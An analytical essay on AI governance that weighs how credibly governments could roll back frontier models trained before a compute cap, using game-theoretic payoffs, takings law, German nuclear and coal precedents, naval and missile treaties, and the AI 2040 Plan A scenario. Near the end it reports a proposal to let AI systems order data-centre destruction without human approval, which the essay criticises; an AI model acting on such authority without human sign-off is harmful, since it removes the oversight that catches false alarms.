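A threat of rollback could encourage developers to release weights openly. Take the developer whose model costs 5 to train. The model is worth 30 if the developer can keep the weights private and sell access, but only 1 if the regulator withdraws it at once. Suppose publishing the weights would be worth 6 whatever the regulator did, because it would attract customers to the developer's other products and weaken its rivals.

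If the developer puts the chance of rollback at 80 percent, keeping the weights private is worth 6.8 on average, so it races and keeps them private. At 90 percent, keeping them private is worth only 3.9, which is less than the cost of training. The threat would then deter the developer if it couldn't publish the weights, but it can, so it trains the model and publishes them for a profit of 1. Making the threat more credible therefore doesn't prevent the model from being trained, and it leaves the regulator unable to withdraw it.

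Many developers would gain less than 6 from open release, particularly those that earn their revenue by selling access. For the others, the regulator would have to forbid publishing the weights of any model above the cap's limit, and do so before the threat of rollback became credible. Outside researchers and small companies would then be less able to study these models closely or run them without depending on their developers.

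Developers could also respond by never releasing the model. They might use it internally to write software, do research or train smaller models, and give customers only the resulting products. If internal use was worth 4 over the life of the cap, the residual value would rise from 1 to 5, which is the full cost of training. An order that only ended public access would not reduce that value.

A rollback rule would therefore have to cover all use of a pre-cap model, including use by its developer. Miotti's treaty does this by prohibiting possession as well as deployment. To enforce such a rule, inspectors would need regular access to developers' own data centres, because a model used only internally has no customers who would notice that it was still running.

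## Penalties, deposits and compensation

Governments are too reluctant to withdraw pre-cap models, rather than too eager, because they gain much less from withdrawing a model than from taking its profits while leaving it in use. Withdrawal raises no money and deprives users of something they value. Economists who study hold-up usually warn of the opposite problem, in which governments take too much from companies that can no longer undo their investments, as is the case for a developer that has already paid for a training run.

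### Taking the profits and leaving the model

In Kydland and Prescott's patent example, a government that refuses to protect an existing invention takes away the inventor's profit, but everyone can still use the invention at a lower price. They add that few people would seriously propose this. Economists instead ask how long a patent should last, weighing the incentive to invent against the cost of monopoly prices.

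Fischer's *Dynamic inconsistency, cooperation and the benevolent dissembling government* (1980) studies the same temptation in taxes on savings. *Dynamic (Time) Inconsistency*, a set of UC Davis lecture slides, solves his model backward from the second period, when the government can tax wages or the capital that households built up in the first. A tax on wages discourages work, but the capital already exists, so the government taxes only capital. Households that expect this save less.

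In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described a version of this problem in foreign investment, which he called the obsolescing bargain. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) explain in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* that a company that could invest in several countries gets good terms from the one it chooses. Once the company has built a mine there, it can't move the mine, and the government raises the company's taxes or seizes the mine.

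In all these cases, the asset keeps working after the government takes its value. In the regulator's game, society's payoff is −3 if the regulator keeps the model whose harm H is 8, and −7 if it withdraws the model. If the regulator keeps the model but takes the developer's profits, the payoff is still −3, apart from the cost of collection, because the money only moves from the developer to the government. The regulator loses nothing by carrying out this threat and gains revenue, so developers have more reason to believe it than a threat of withdrawal.

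According to the IMF's *Once And For All* (2013), a one-off levy on wealth leaves behaviour unchanged only if nobody anticipates it and everyone is certain that it won't be repeated. A levy on pre-cap models would be meant to change behaviour, by leading developers to anticipate it and cancel their training runs.

But revenue from a levy could weaken a rollback threat. When H is 13, the regulator withdraws the model because that gives −7 instead of −8. If the government collected a levy on the model and counted the revenue as a gain of 2, it would value keeping the model at −6 and would leave it in use. A levy therefore suits models that are useful on balance, because a dangerous model would stay in use while it brought in revenue.

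### Why governments often leave the profits alone

Governments seize profits less often than Vernon's theory predicts. Eden and colleagues report that foreign companies mostly kept the terms they had negotiated, especially high-technology manufacturers, whose knowledge is hard to copy and whose next product the host country wants. The Mexican government had the most power over foreign carmakers when they first arrived, and lost some of it once the carmakers had strong ties to local firms. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had built alliances in Chile and abroad, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no Chilean allies, got none.

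A leading AI developer has many allies among its customers and suppliers. But its promise of better models would be less persuasive under a cap, because it could no longer train a larger successor.

A model is much easier to move than a mine, since a developer can copy the weights to another country in hours. Its customers stay where they are, so a government could tax sales to them instead. Several countries already tax large internet companies' local revenue this way, but the companies' home government may object. Canada cancelled its tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A home government may also be reluctant to impose a levy itself, because the levy would leave its leading developer with less money for chips and researchers than foreign rivals have. Foreign investors often have legal protection as well. Sauvant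 and Wells (2021), in *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain*, point out that international agreements now make it hard for governments to renegotiate natural resource contracts when profits are unexpectedly large.

Even a determined government may collect much less than it demands. In 1945 France introduced a one-off tax on wealth, with rates of up to 100 percent on gains made during the war. Brassac (2026), in *Taxing Wealth & Enrichment*, finds that taxpayers owed about 12 percent of a year's national income but paid only about 3.2 percent. They paid over several years, while prices rose by around 50 percent a year. Much wartime enrichment escaped the tax, although Brassac considers the tax fairly successful given what it could realistically achieve. Hungary quickly repealed a similar levy in the 1920s because landowners and farmers opposed it, according to Economics Observatory.

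Courts can also undo a levy. From January 2011, Germany charged nuclear power companies €145 for each gram of fissile fuel they loaded into a reactor. The Local's *Germany ordered to pay energy giants billions over illegal nuclear tax* (2017) explains that the tax followed a decision to let reactors run for longer, and stayed in place after the government reversed that decision. In 2017 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government had never had the power to impose it. World Nuclear News' *German high court rules nuclear fuel tax illegal* puts the potential refunds at €6.3 billion. This mistake was easy to correct because the state could return the money, whereas a government that wrongly withdrew a model couldn't give users back the work they had lost.

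A threat to take profits is therefore easier to believe than a threat to withdraw the model, but developers may still expect to keep much of the money. In the earlier example, the government would have to collect more than 25 of the 30 that the model is worth to make training unprofitable. In France, taxpayers ended up paying about a quarter of what they originally owed.

### A penalty on top of withdrawal

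A government could instead keep the rollback threat and add a penalty, F, which the developer pays if the regulator withdraws its model. In the deterrence formula, the penalty increases what a developer stands to lose from a rollback, so racing stops only if

q ≥ (V − C − A) / (V − E − R + F).

Even certain rollback would not deter the earlier developer, with V = 30, C = 5, A = 0, E = 4 and R = 3. With a penalty of 20, the formula shows that a rollback probability above 25/43, or about 58 percent, would deter it.

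The table shows the smallest penalty that would deter this developer, first in the units of the example and then in dollars, assuming the training run cost $500 million.

| Believed chance of rollback (q) | Penalty needed (F) | In dollars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 2 | $200 million |
| 90% | 4.8 | $480 million |
| 80% | 8.3 | $830 million |
| 50% | 27 | $2.7 billion |
| 25% | 77 | $7.7 billion |

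The penalty rises steeply at the bottom of the table because the developer pays it only if the regulator withdraws the model. Charging the developer whether or not the model is withdrawn would be more effective. If the developer were certain to pay 20, the required chance of rollback would be (25 − 20)/23, or about 22 percent.

However, training a large model before the cap is legal, and governments can't simply punish people for something that was legal when they did it. The US Constitution, for example, forbids retroactive criminal punishment. A government would have to pass the charge before developers started their runs, which raises the question of why it wouldn't impose the cap right away. It might be waiting for other countries to agree, in which case a refundable deposit would be easier to defend than a charge, since developers would get their money back if the cap never came.

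### When the money is at stake

A developer pays a fine only after the government has found a violation and won in court. By then the developer may have spent the money or owe it to its lenders. A fine large enough to bankrupt a company also hurts its employees and customers, so a government may hesitate to collect it. The TikTok law carried enormous penalties, but the president still did not enforce it.

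Laws can also make executives personally liable. Someone willing to gamble a company's money might not risk prison. The offence would have to be something done after the cap took effect, such as running a withdrawn model or lying about copies of its weights. Personal liability would help enforce a withdrawal order, but it wouldn't deter a developer that planned to race, take its early profits and then obey the order.

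A deposit puts the developer's money at stake before training begins. Suppose a developer must lodge 25 with an independent trustee before it starts a run above the limit. It gets the money back if it stops using the model by the deadline and inspectors can account for the copies. If the model is still running, for whatever reason, the developer loses the deposit. Keeping the model is then worth 30 − 25 = 5 to the developer, and giving it up is worth 7 (4 in early earnings and 3 in residual value). The developer therefore withdraws the model without the regulator having to give an unpopular order.

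This developer still makes a profit of 2 by racing, because it spends 5 and ends up with 7. The cost of tying up the deposit could cancel that profit. If capital costs 8 percent a year, depositing 25 for a year costs 2. If capital costs less, the government could add a non-refundable fee.

The trustee would also need somewhere to send a forfeited deposit. If the government received it, officials short of money might welcome a missed deadline. Paying it to developers that had trained nothing above the limit would avoid this and give them a reason to oppose any waiver.

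### Deposits from coal mines

American coal mines provide a long record of such deposits. Under the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, a company must provide a bond before it starts digging and gets it back once it has restored the land. The bond should cover what the state would have to spend if the company abandoned the mine.

Some of these bonds were "self-bonds", which are only a company's own promise to pay. The law lets states accept them from financially strong companies. When Alpha Natural Resources went bankrupt in 2015 and Arch Coal in 2016, Wyoming held self-bonds of $411 million from Alpha and $486 million from Arch. It settled for priority claims of $61 million and $75 million while the companies reorganised. Insurers later issued new bonds covering the mines, so the state avoided a loss, but it had little protection until then.

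Collecting a bond can be difficult too. West Virginia caps many bonds at $5,000 an acre, whatever it costs to restore the land, and relies on a shared fund to pay the rest. In 2020 a company called ERP Environmental Fund, which held about a hundred mining permits there, ran out of money. The state asked a court to appoint a receiver instead of collecting all the bonds at once, because it feared that so many abandoned mines would overwhelm the shared fund. Officials hesitated to take money they had a legal right to, for much the same reason that a regulator might spare pre-cap models after a general race.

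A deposit for a pre-cap model should therefore be in cash or safe government bonds, and a regulator should be able to keep one developer's deposit without endangering the rest of the system. The amount is harder to set than for a mine bond, which has to cover only the cost of restoration. The deposit for a model has to exceed what the developer gains by keeping it. If V rose from 30 to 50 after training, a deposit of 25 would no longer lead the developer to withdraw the model. The law could require the developer to add to the deposit as its revenue grew.

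### Paying developers for withdrawn models

A developer that receives compensation for a withdrawn model has less reason to fight the order in court or mobilise its users, but it also loses less by racing. Suppose the regulator withdraws a model on its release day, so that E is 0, and the residual value is 1. A developer that is certain of this outcome expects to lose 4 by racing. If the government refunds the training cost of 5, the developer instead gains 1, so it races however likely it thinks rollback is. A partial refund can also make racing profitable. If developers put the chance of rollback at 90 percent, any payment above about 1.2 is enough.

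Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984), in *The Taking of Land*, reach a similar conclusion about land that a government might take for a road or a park. Miceli and Segerson (2007), in *Private Property, Public Use, and Just Compensation*, derive it with a simple model. An owner invests x in a piece of land, which makes it worth v(x). The government takes the land with probability p, which doesn't depend on the investment, and pays compensation of k(x). An investment in land that the government then takes is wasted, so society does best when

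(1 − p)v′(x) = 1,

where v′(x) is the value that one more dollar of investment adds to the land. The owner also counts the extra compensation from that dollar, k′(x), and so invests until

(1 − p)v′(x) + pk′(x) = 1.

The owner makes the best choice for society only if k′(x) is zero, which means that compensation does not vary with the investment. It can be a fixed sum or nothing. For example, let v(x) be 10√x and p be 50 percent. The best investment for society is then 6.25, but an owner who expects full compensation invests 25, as if there were no risk of losing the land.

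In this model, too much investment only wastes money. Racing also harms other people, so refusing compensation may not be enough to prevent it, and the government may have to add a penalty.

The result changes if the owner's investment affects whether the government takes the land. Suppose the government takes land only when a public project is worth more than the land is to its owner. An owner who expects no compensation then builds too much, to make the land too valuable to take. AI developers have the same motive to grow "too big to ban". Miceli and Segerson propose paying what the land would have been worth if the owner had invested the right amount. For pre-cap models, the right amount of racing may be none, in which case developers would receive nothing under this rule.

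Blume and colleagues make an exception for a government that counts only its own budget, which may take too much land unless it has to pay for it. A regulator is more likely to withdraw too few models, but a strict rollback body that ignored disruption could withdraw too many. Having to compensate users would make it take their losses into account.

Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, disputes the original result and argues that the compensation rule does not affect how much landowners invest. But the landowners in his model also authorise how much land the government acquires, whereas a handful of AI developers would be drawing compensation from taxpayers who had no say in their training runs.

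Governments could also pay developers not to race, which would raise A, the value of abstaining. If abstaining were worth 3, the required chance of rollback in the example with E = 0 and R = 1 would fall from 86 percent to 76 percent. Companies that had never planned a large run would claim the money too, so the government would have to limit the offer to the few with enough chips for one.

### Paying users instead

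Users have a better claim to compensation than developers, since they had no part in the decision to train the model. Paying them would shift the disruption cost to taxpayers without reducing it, but it could reduce P, the political penalty for ordering a withdrawal. When H was 13 and P was 2, the regulator kept a model that society would have been better off without. If compensation reduced P below 1, the regulator would withdraw the model.

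But customers who expect the government to cover all their switching costs will adopt a model sooner and put less effort into keeping a fallback. Withdrawal then causes more disruption, and the developer earns more before it happens, so compensating customers partly benefits the developer. By Blume and colleagues' reasoning, the payment should not increase with a customer's dependence on the model. The government could pay each customer a fixed sum, or a fixed share of the cost of moving to a permitted model. It could fund this through a fee on sales of pre-cap models, so that those who profited from the model paid for the changeover in advance.

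### What investors expected from Germany's coal policy

Investors may count on compensation even before a government has offered any. In March 2015, Germany's economy ministry proposed a levy on power plants more than 20 years old whose carbon emissions exceeded a set amount. The levy would mainly have affected plants burning lignite, a highly polluting form of coal. Sen and von Schickfus (2019), in *Climate Policy, Stranded Assets, and Investors’ Expectations*, estimate that it would have cut profits by 18 percent at RWE, the listed company that relied most on lignite. Yet RWE's share price didn't react significantly. Trading in electricity futures jumped when the news broke, which shows that the proposal was a surprise.

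A trade union then proposed paying the companies to keep some plants in reserve instead, and the governing parties agreed in July. Von Schickfus attributes the change to pressure from lobby groups and politicians in the coalition. Under the new plan, the companies would receive €1.61 billion for taking 2.7 gigawatts of lignite capacity off the market. RWE's shares didn't react significantly to this plan either.

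The utilities' shares fell only after reports that the compensation payments might break the European Union's state aid rules. Sen and von Schickfus compare share prices around three such announcements with what the wider market would predict. On average, RWE's shares did about 10 percent worse than predicted over five days, and E.ON's did about 7 percent worse. The economists conclude that investors had expected compensation from the start.

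The pattern supports them, but the size of the falls is puzzling. E.ON's average comes entirely from one announcement in September, when its shares did 22 percent worse than predicted, although old lignite plants made up only 8 percent of its generating capacity. One of RWE's falls also coincided with disappointing earnings. Sen and von Schickfus checked for other news and found it did not account for the overall result.

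If AI developers think as these investors did, announcing a rollback won't deter them, because they will expect the government to compensate them. In a summary of *Climate Policy, Stranded Assets, and Investors’ Expectations*, the economists advise governments to commit to a clear path, to fixed compensation or to both. Regulators could use the economists' method to test whether a rollback threat is credible. If an announcement surprised the market but hardly affected the shares of the developers it threatened, investors probably expected a reprieve or a payment.

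### What Germany paid to close its nuclear plants

The closure of Germany's nuclear plants shows how much a government may owe when it shuts down a technology that still works. A 2002 law limited how much more electricity each plant could produce. In December 2010, parliament raised these limits enough for the plants to run an average of 12 more years. Three months later, a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. In July 2011, parliament cancelled the extension and set closing dates for the first time.

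The power companies challenged the new law, but the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of it (*The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act*, 2016). It ruled that the closures were not expropriation because the state had acquired nothing. The companies had done nothing to earn the 2010 extension, so cancelling it did not in itself require compensation. The court also held that Parliament could respond to the public's greater fear of nuclear power, even though Fukushima had revealed no new dangers.

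But the court found that two companies could no longer use up their 2002 allowances, which had been part of the original bargain for ending nuclear power. It also required some settlement for investments that companies had made between December 8, 2010, when parliament approved the extension, and March 16, 2011, when the environment ministry gave notice of a moratorium. After that notice, companies could no longer claim they had relied on the extension.

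Parliament first tried to put this right in 2018, but its amendment never took effect. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), Parliament was still obliged to give the companies new rules two years later. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies €2.4 billion. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros* reports that Sweden's state-owned Vattenfall got €1.425 billion and RWE €880 million. In return, the companies dropped their legal claims, including a case before an arbitration court in Washington.

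The companies received far more for electricity they could no longer produce than for investments made while the extension lasted. RWE (2021) describes a rate of €33.22 per megawatt-hour for 25.9 million megawatt-hours, or about €860 million. It expected about €20 million for wasted investments.

The last three plants closed in April 2023, a few months late because of an energy crisis. Germany had removed an established technology and paid the plants' owners much less than they had wanted. This is an encouraging precedent for rollback, but the phase-out had been law since 2002 and had broad public support.

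The two German court cases also complicate the choice between withdrawing a model and taking its profits. The court let the state close reactors with limited compensation, partly because the state gained no property from doing so. The fuel tax did raise money for the state, and the court struck it down, though not for that reason. Taking profits may be politically easier for governments than ordering a withdrawal, but legally harder.

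### Early notice and American takings law

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Miceli and Segerson explain that courts always require payment when the government physically acquires property, but seldom when it only restricts the property's use. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that Kansas could ban breweries as a public nuisance without paying their owners. In *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon* (1922), it held that a regulation that "goes too far" in reducing a property's value is also a taking. In *Penn Central* (1978), it said courts should also consider whether a regulation upsets "distinct, investment-backed expectations".

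A developer would probably rely on *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), in which the Court held that a state must normally compensate a landowner if it removes all economically beneficial use of the land. The developer's case would be weaker than a landowner's, because the Court also said that owners of movable property should know that new rules on commerce might make it worthless. The Court made an exception for uses that a state's nuisance law already forbade, but a government could hardly call a useful model with no visible harm a nuisance.

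Seizing the weights would be riskier for the government than banning their use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that the government must pay when it physically takes movable goods, just as it must for land. An order to hand over the only copy of a model for safekeeping could therefore lead to a compensation claim, while an order to stop running it would not.

The closest American precedent on the effect of early notice is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case over secret research that the chemical company Monsanto gave the EPA to register pesticides. The agency could use this research to assess competitors' products. The Court held that Monsanto might have a claim for research it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality, but not for research it submitted after the law changed, because by then it knew how the agency could use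 it. A developer that started a training run after a government had announced a withdrawal date would be in a similar position.

Notice doesn't defeat every compensation claim. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), the Court held that a landowner's claim was not barred just because he had acquired the land after the restriction took effect. A government would get the most from a notice by naming the training date after which it will pay no compensation and clearly describing the models it means to withdraw.

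The government would also have to act consistently with its notice. If it later gave a pre-cap model open-ended approval, or signed a ten-year contract to use one, the developer could argue that officials had encouraged it to invest, as the German power companies successfully argued. A licence that expired on a stated date would make that argument harder.

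## Rollback agreed between rival states

A government deciding alone whether to withdraw a pre-cap model weighs only what its own country would gain or lose. Under an international cap, it also cares about models in other countries. It would like its own developers to keep their models while its rivals' developers lose theirs, and if every government insists on that, nobody withdraws anything. But a government can offer to withdraw its models if a rival does the same, which may give it a reason to carry out a rollback it would not order alone.

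### When one withdrawal pays for another

Suppose two states each have one pre-cap model. Each state gains 4 from keeping its own model, as in the earlier example where the harm H was 8. It loses 6 if the other state keeps its model, because it fears an accident, an attack or falling behind. The table shows each outcome relative to both states withdrawing, with State 1's result first.

| | State 2 withdraws | State 2 keeps |
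| --- | --- | --- |
| **State 1 withdraws** | 0, 0 | −6, 4 |
| **State 1 keeps** | 4, −6 | −2, −2 |

If the states choose only once, each does better by keeping its model, whatever the other does. Both end up with −2, when they could have had 0 by both withdrawing their models.

But a withdrawal has to last, and either state can end it by switching its model back on. Let the table show the results for one month, and suppose each state keeps its model off until it discovers that the other has cheated, then switches its own back on for good. A cheat gets 4 a month until the other state finds out and −2 a month afterwards. Let g be the monthly gain from keeping one's own model, c the monthly cost of the rival's, n the number of months before discovery, and δ the weight a government gives to next month relative to this one. Cheating doesn't pay if

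δⁿ ≥ g/c.

Here g/c is 4/6, or about 0.67. A government that values next month at 99 percent of this month would keep the bargain even if cheating went undetected for 40 months. One that values it at 90 percent, perhaps because it faces an election or a war, would keep the bargain only if the other state could detect cheating within three months.

A state can credibly threaten to switch its model back on if its rival does, because doing so would improve its payoff from −6 to −2. But both states would then gain by renegotiating the agreement, and a government that expects to be forgiven has less reason not to cheat.

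This bargain gives developers a reason to take rollback more seriously. A government that spares its leading company's model now loses the rival's withdrawal, so it ends up worse off by 2 instead of gaining 4.

But the bargain works only if each state fears the rival's model more than it values its own. If the rival's model reduced each state's payoff by only 3, both states would get 1 by keeping their models, so they would agree to keep them. Reciprocity therefore does little to get useful models withdrawn when neither state fears the other's.

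A state that is far ahead may also have too much to lose from mutual withdrawal. If its own model brought it a benefit of 7 a month and the rival's model did it only 5 a month of harm, it would gain a net 2 a month when both kept their models, and it would not prefer mutual withdrawal however patient it was. The other state would have to add something worth at least 2 a month, such as a trade concession.

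Leading American companies mostly keep their best models' weights private, while many Chinese developers publish theirs. A mutual rollback could therefore shut down the American models while anyone with a copy could still run the Chinese ones. American negotiators would probably want something in return for accepting this.

Each state must also be able to see what the other is doing. A model that serves millions of customers is hard to hide, but one that a company or an army uses internally is not. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors inside each country's AI labs. It points out that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments, so they could give inspectors access to these records.

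Inspectors could also monitor AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing ones. The missing 1.5 percent would be a bigger problem for a rollback than for a training cap, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training a new one.

### The Washington Naval Treaty and the battleship Mutsu

The United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships when they met in Washington in November 1921. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by proposing that they stop for ten years and scrap 66 ships between them. Fifteen were American ships still under construction, on which the United States had already spent more than $300 million. His plan would have left the American, British and Japanese fleets in a ratio of 5:5:3.

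Navy General Board, a naval history site, explains that all the main powers had strong reasons to cut naval spending. That made their bargain much easier than one over AI models, because a government stops paying for crew and fuel when it scraps a battleship but loses tax revenue and angers users when it withdraws a popular model.

Even so, governments prepared for the talks by gaining more to bargain with. Britain formally ordered four battlecruisers a few weeks before the conference. According to Navy General Board, historians agree that it ordered them purely as bargaining chips, and the Treasury never intended to pay for them. Governments that expected an AI rollback might encourage training runs for the same reason.

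The hardest dispute was over the Japanese battleship Mutsu. Naval Gazing (2018) explains that Hughes would have let each power keep a single battleship of the newest generation, designed after the Battle of Jutland in 1916. Britain would keep Hood, the United States Maryland and Japan Nagato. Hughes listed Mutsu, Nagato's sister ship, for scrapping as unfinished. The Japanese delegates replied that their navy had commissioned her a few weeks earlier. Schoolchildren had also donated much of the money for her, and the delegates thought scrapping her would damage public morale too much.

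In December, Japan accepted the 5:5:3 ratio, but its chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, pleaded to keep the battleship Mutsu because people in Japan felt so strongly about it. Hughes was sympathetic. Arthur Balfour agreed for Britain, on condition that the ratio stayed the same and that Japan scrapped an older ship in its place. The United States and Britain then received matching exceptions, which the three governments wrote into the treaty they signed in February 1922.

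| State | New ships it could keep or build | Older ships it scrapped in return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | Mutsu | Settsu |
| United States | Colorado and West Virginia, both over 90 percent complete | Delaware and North Dakota |
| Britain | Two new ships, later named Nelson and Rodney | Thunderer, King George V, Ajax and Centurion |

Japan gave up both Settsu and its equality with the United States and Britain in the newest battleships to keep Mutsu. Hughes's plan would have left each power with one of these ships, but the final treaty allowed the United States and Britain three each and Japan two. These concessions were large enough to discourage similar requests, and because the negotiators could count ships and tons, everyone could check that the exchange was fair.

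But the three powers together now had eight of the newest battleships instead of three. Matching exceptions preserved the balance between them by weakening the limit for everyone. If China insisted on keeping one popular AI model and the United States kept two in return, neither might feel cheated, but the danger from pre-cap models would be greater. The two governments would also struggle to agree on a fair exchange, because AI models have no measure of value as clear as a warship's tonnage, and training compute is only a rough substitute.

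Japan also benefited from finishing Mutsu early, since its argument for keeping the ship would have been much weaker if builders had still been working on it. Exempting completed AI models from rollback would similarly encourage a race to finish training before the cap.

The powers kept some of the value of the ships they gave up. The treaty let the United States and Japan turn unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers, and two of the Japanese conversions, Akagi and Kaga, later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

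The agreement also depended on a wider political settlement. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922) describes the American plan as first improving relations in the Far East, which would make war less likely and so allow a limit on arms. The U.S. Naval Institute recounts that Britain and Japan replaced their alliance, which the Americans distrusted, with a four-power pact. When relations soured, Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty, which ended two years later.

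### Destroying missiles under inspection

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further by abolishing a whole class of weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. The Soviet Union accepted the larger cut because it had more missiles, and in exchange the United States destroyed missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

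Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each sent inspectors to watch the other destroy its missiles. For thirteen years, inspectors could also visit former production sites. Scher and colleagues describe how they watched the exits around the clock and could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. The complete ban made violations easier to prove, because a single banned missile was enough evidence. But both countries could remove the nuclear warheads and guidance systems before destroying the missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of breaking it.

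Battleships and missiles differ from AI mainly in that no civilian relied on them to do a job. Shipyard workers lost work, but no hospital or bank had to replace anything, so the disruption cost, D, in the regulator's game was close to zero. The two treaties therefore show that rivals can agree to destroy expensive things they already have, but not that they could do so over the objections of millions of users.

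Critics of the analogy can add that hidden copies of a model may survive its withdrawal. Arms treaties also tend not to last. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START treaties limiting long-range nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before the final one expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Withdrawn models could return to use once a treaty ended, unlike the battleships scrapped under theirs.

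The strongest reply is that a rollback only has to last long enough that racing isn't worthwhile, and the limits in the Washington Naval Treaty held for well over a decade.

### How AI 2040: Plan A treats existing models

The most detailed recent proposal for a deal between the United States and China is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on July 9. The group calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the two countries slow AI development so that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

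Plan A grandfathers existing models. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the deal begins with a temporary halt to all new training, which inspectors would probably enforce by checking that data centres only run finished models. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, also describes existing systems as staying in use. After long negotiations, companies start training again under a capability limit that both countries raise together.

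This approach reduces the reward for racing without withdrawing any models. Companies have to publish their research methods, so competitors can catch up, and a model trained just before the deal loses its lead once training resumes. In the deterrence formula, V, the value of a model its developer may keep, is therefore lower than under a permanent cap. However, a developer could still profit from the model during the halt, and would profit more the longer the negotiations lasted.

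If the best models stayed in use, a state that broke the agreement would also start closer to dangerous AI and progress faster, because such models help researchers write code and run experiments. The nuclear agreement with Iran addressed a similar problem by limiting the country's uranium and centrifuges, so that it would need about a year to make enough material for a bomb and other countries would have time to react.

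Suppose inspectors need six months to discover a secret AI project and governments need another six to stop it. If the permitted models would let a defector reach dangerous AI in nine months, they are too capable, even if they are harmless themselves. Withdrawing them could give other states more time, but not if the defector kept a hidden copy or could start from an openly released model almost as good.

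Governments could gain time by limiting chips instead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled existing AI chips and the industry that makes them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their draft leaves the chips in place because they expect inspections to work and want people to keep benefiting from AI.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

The part of Plan A that most resembles a rollback applies to hardware. The two countries would keep building data centres during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, they could race with far more computing power than before. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an essay by Tom Davidson, puts the increase at about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. On the AI Futures Project's own estimates, a burst of AI self-improvement that would originally have taken a year might take two weeks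 in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

Plan A therefore makes each country's new data centres easy for the other to destroy, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, describes two methods in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Each country's chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from the other. The two countries could also build their new data centres within each other's reach, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Kokotajlo expects that staff about to lose a data centre to the rival country would destroy the chips themselves.

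Data centres that existed before the deal would survive, so the aim is to return both countries to roughly where they started.

Hardware is a better target than a model in one respect, because it can't be copied onto a portable drive. But destroying a data centre also stops the permitted models that run there, so the disruption is far greater. Davidson doubts that governments would go through with it. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in retaliation, or it could join the race and keep its own. The fear of retaliation that deters an attacker in a nuclear standoff could here deter the country that is supposed to enforce the deal.

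China would have a further reason to hold back. Davidson calculates that by 2040 it would have about half as much computing power as the United States, but only a tenth as much if both lost their new data centres. He also thinks the two sides would have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the defector would soon rebuild. By then, this would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

Kokotajlo accepts that the cost would be enormous, and wants it to be, so that countries would destroy computing power only to prevent something even worse, and not over a tariff dispute. He also concedes that they might fail to destroy it when they should. In his example, a new American president lets companies start building superintelligence because they have some evidence that it is safe. Other governments are worried, but not enough to wreck their economies, so they hope for the best. He still considers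 this better than an unrestricted race, because the world would have had several more years to prepare.

This threat is credible only against a breach that frightens a government more than economic ruin. No government would give up its data centres because a rival had kept one useful, apparently harmless model. A smaller, reversible penalty would be more credible against such a breach. For example, a state could withhold the codes for the rival's chips for a day or restore one of its own withdrawn models.

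Davidson suggests making the large threat firmer by letting reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. That would be a strong commitment device, but it would remove the last chance to catch a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be a false alarm.

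He prefers to avoid the problem by restricting new data centres from the start and letting software improve slowly instead. Countries could build more data centres later if that turned out to be a mistake, but if they built them first, they might have to destroy them, which people would be very reluctant to do. Kokotajlo calls this plan a reasonable alternative but worries that nobody can undo a discovery in software.

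### From sanctions to air strikes

Scher and colleagues mention kill switches and data centres in third countries, but their draft treaty relies on escalating penalties. A state accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The treaty's Executive Council can then demand more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. If there is credible evidence that a country is trying to build superintelligence, any member may respond with cyberattacks, seizure of chips or military strikes. The member that acts must explain its action publicly and stop when the danger has passed, and the other members agree not to retaliate.

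This gives governments small penalties they might really use. But the council must unanimously approve a surprise inspection, so the United States or China could block one at its own sites. The other country would then have to rely on its intelligence services.

The draft's precedents for using force also offer limited reassurance, because in each case the attackers were much stronger than the target and had little reason to fear a nuclear response. The precedents include a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, air strikes on Iran in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Air strikes on Chinese or American data centres could start a war between nuclear powers, regardless of the treaty's terms on retaliation.

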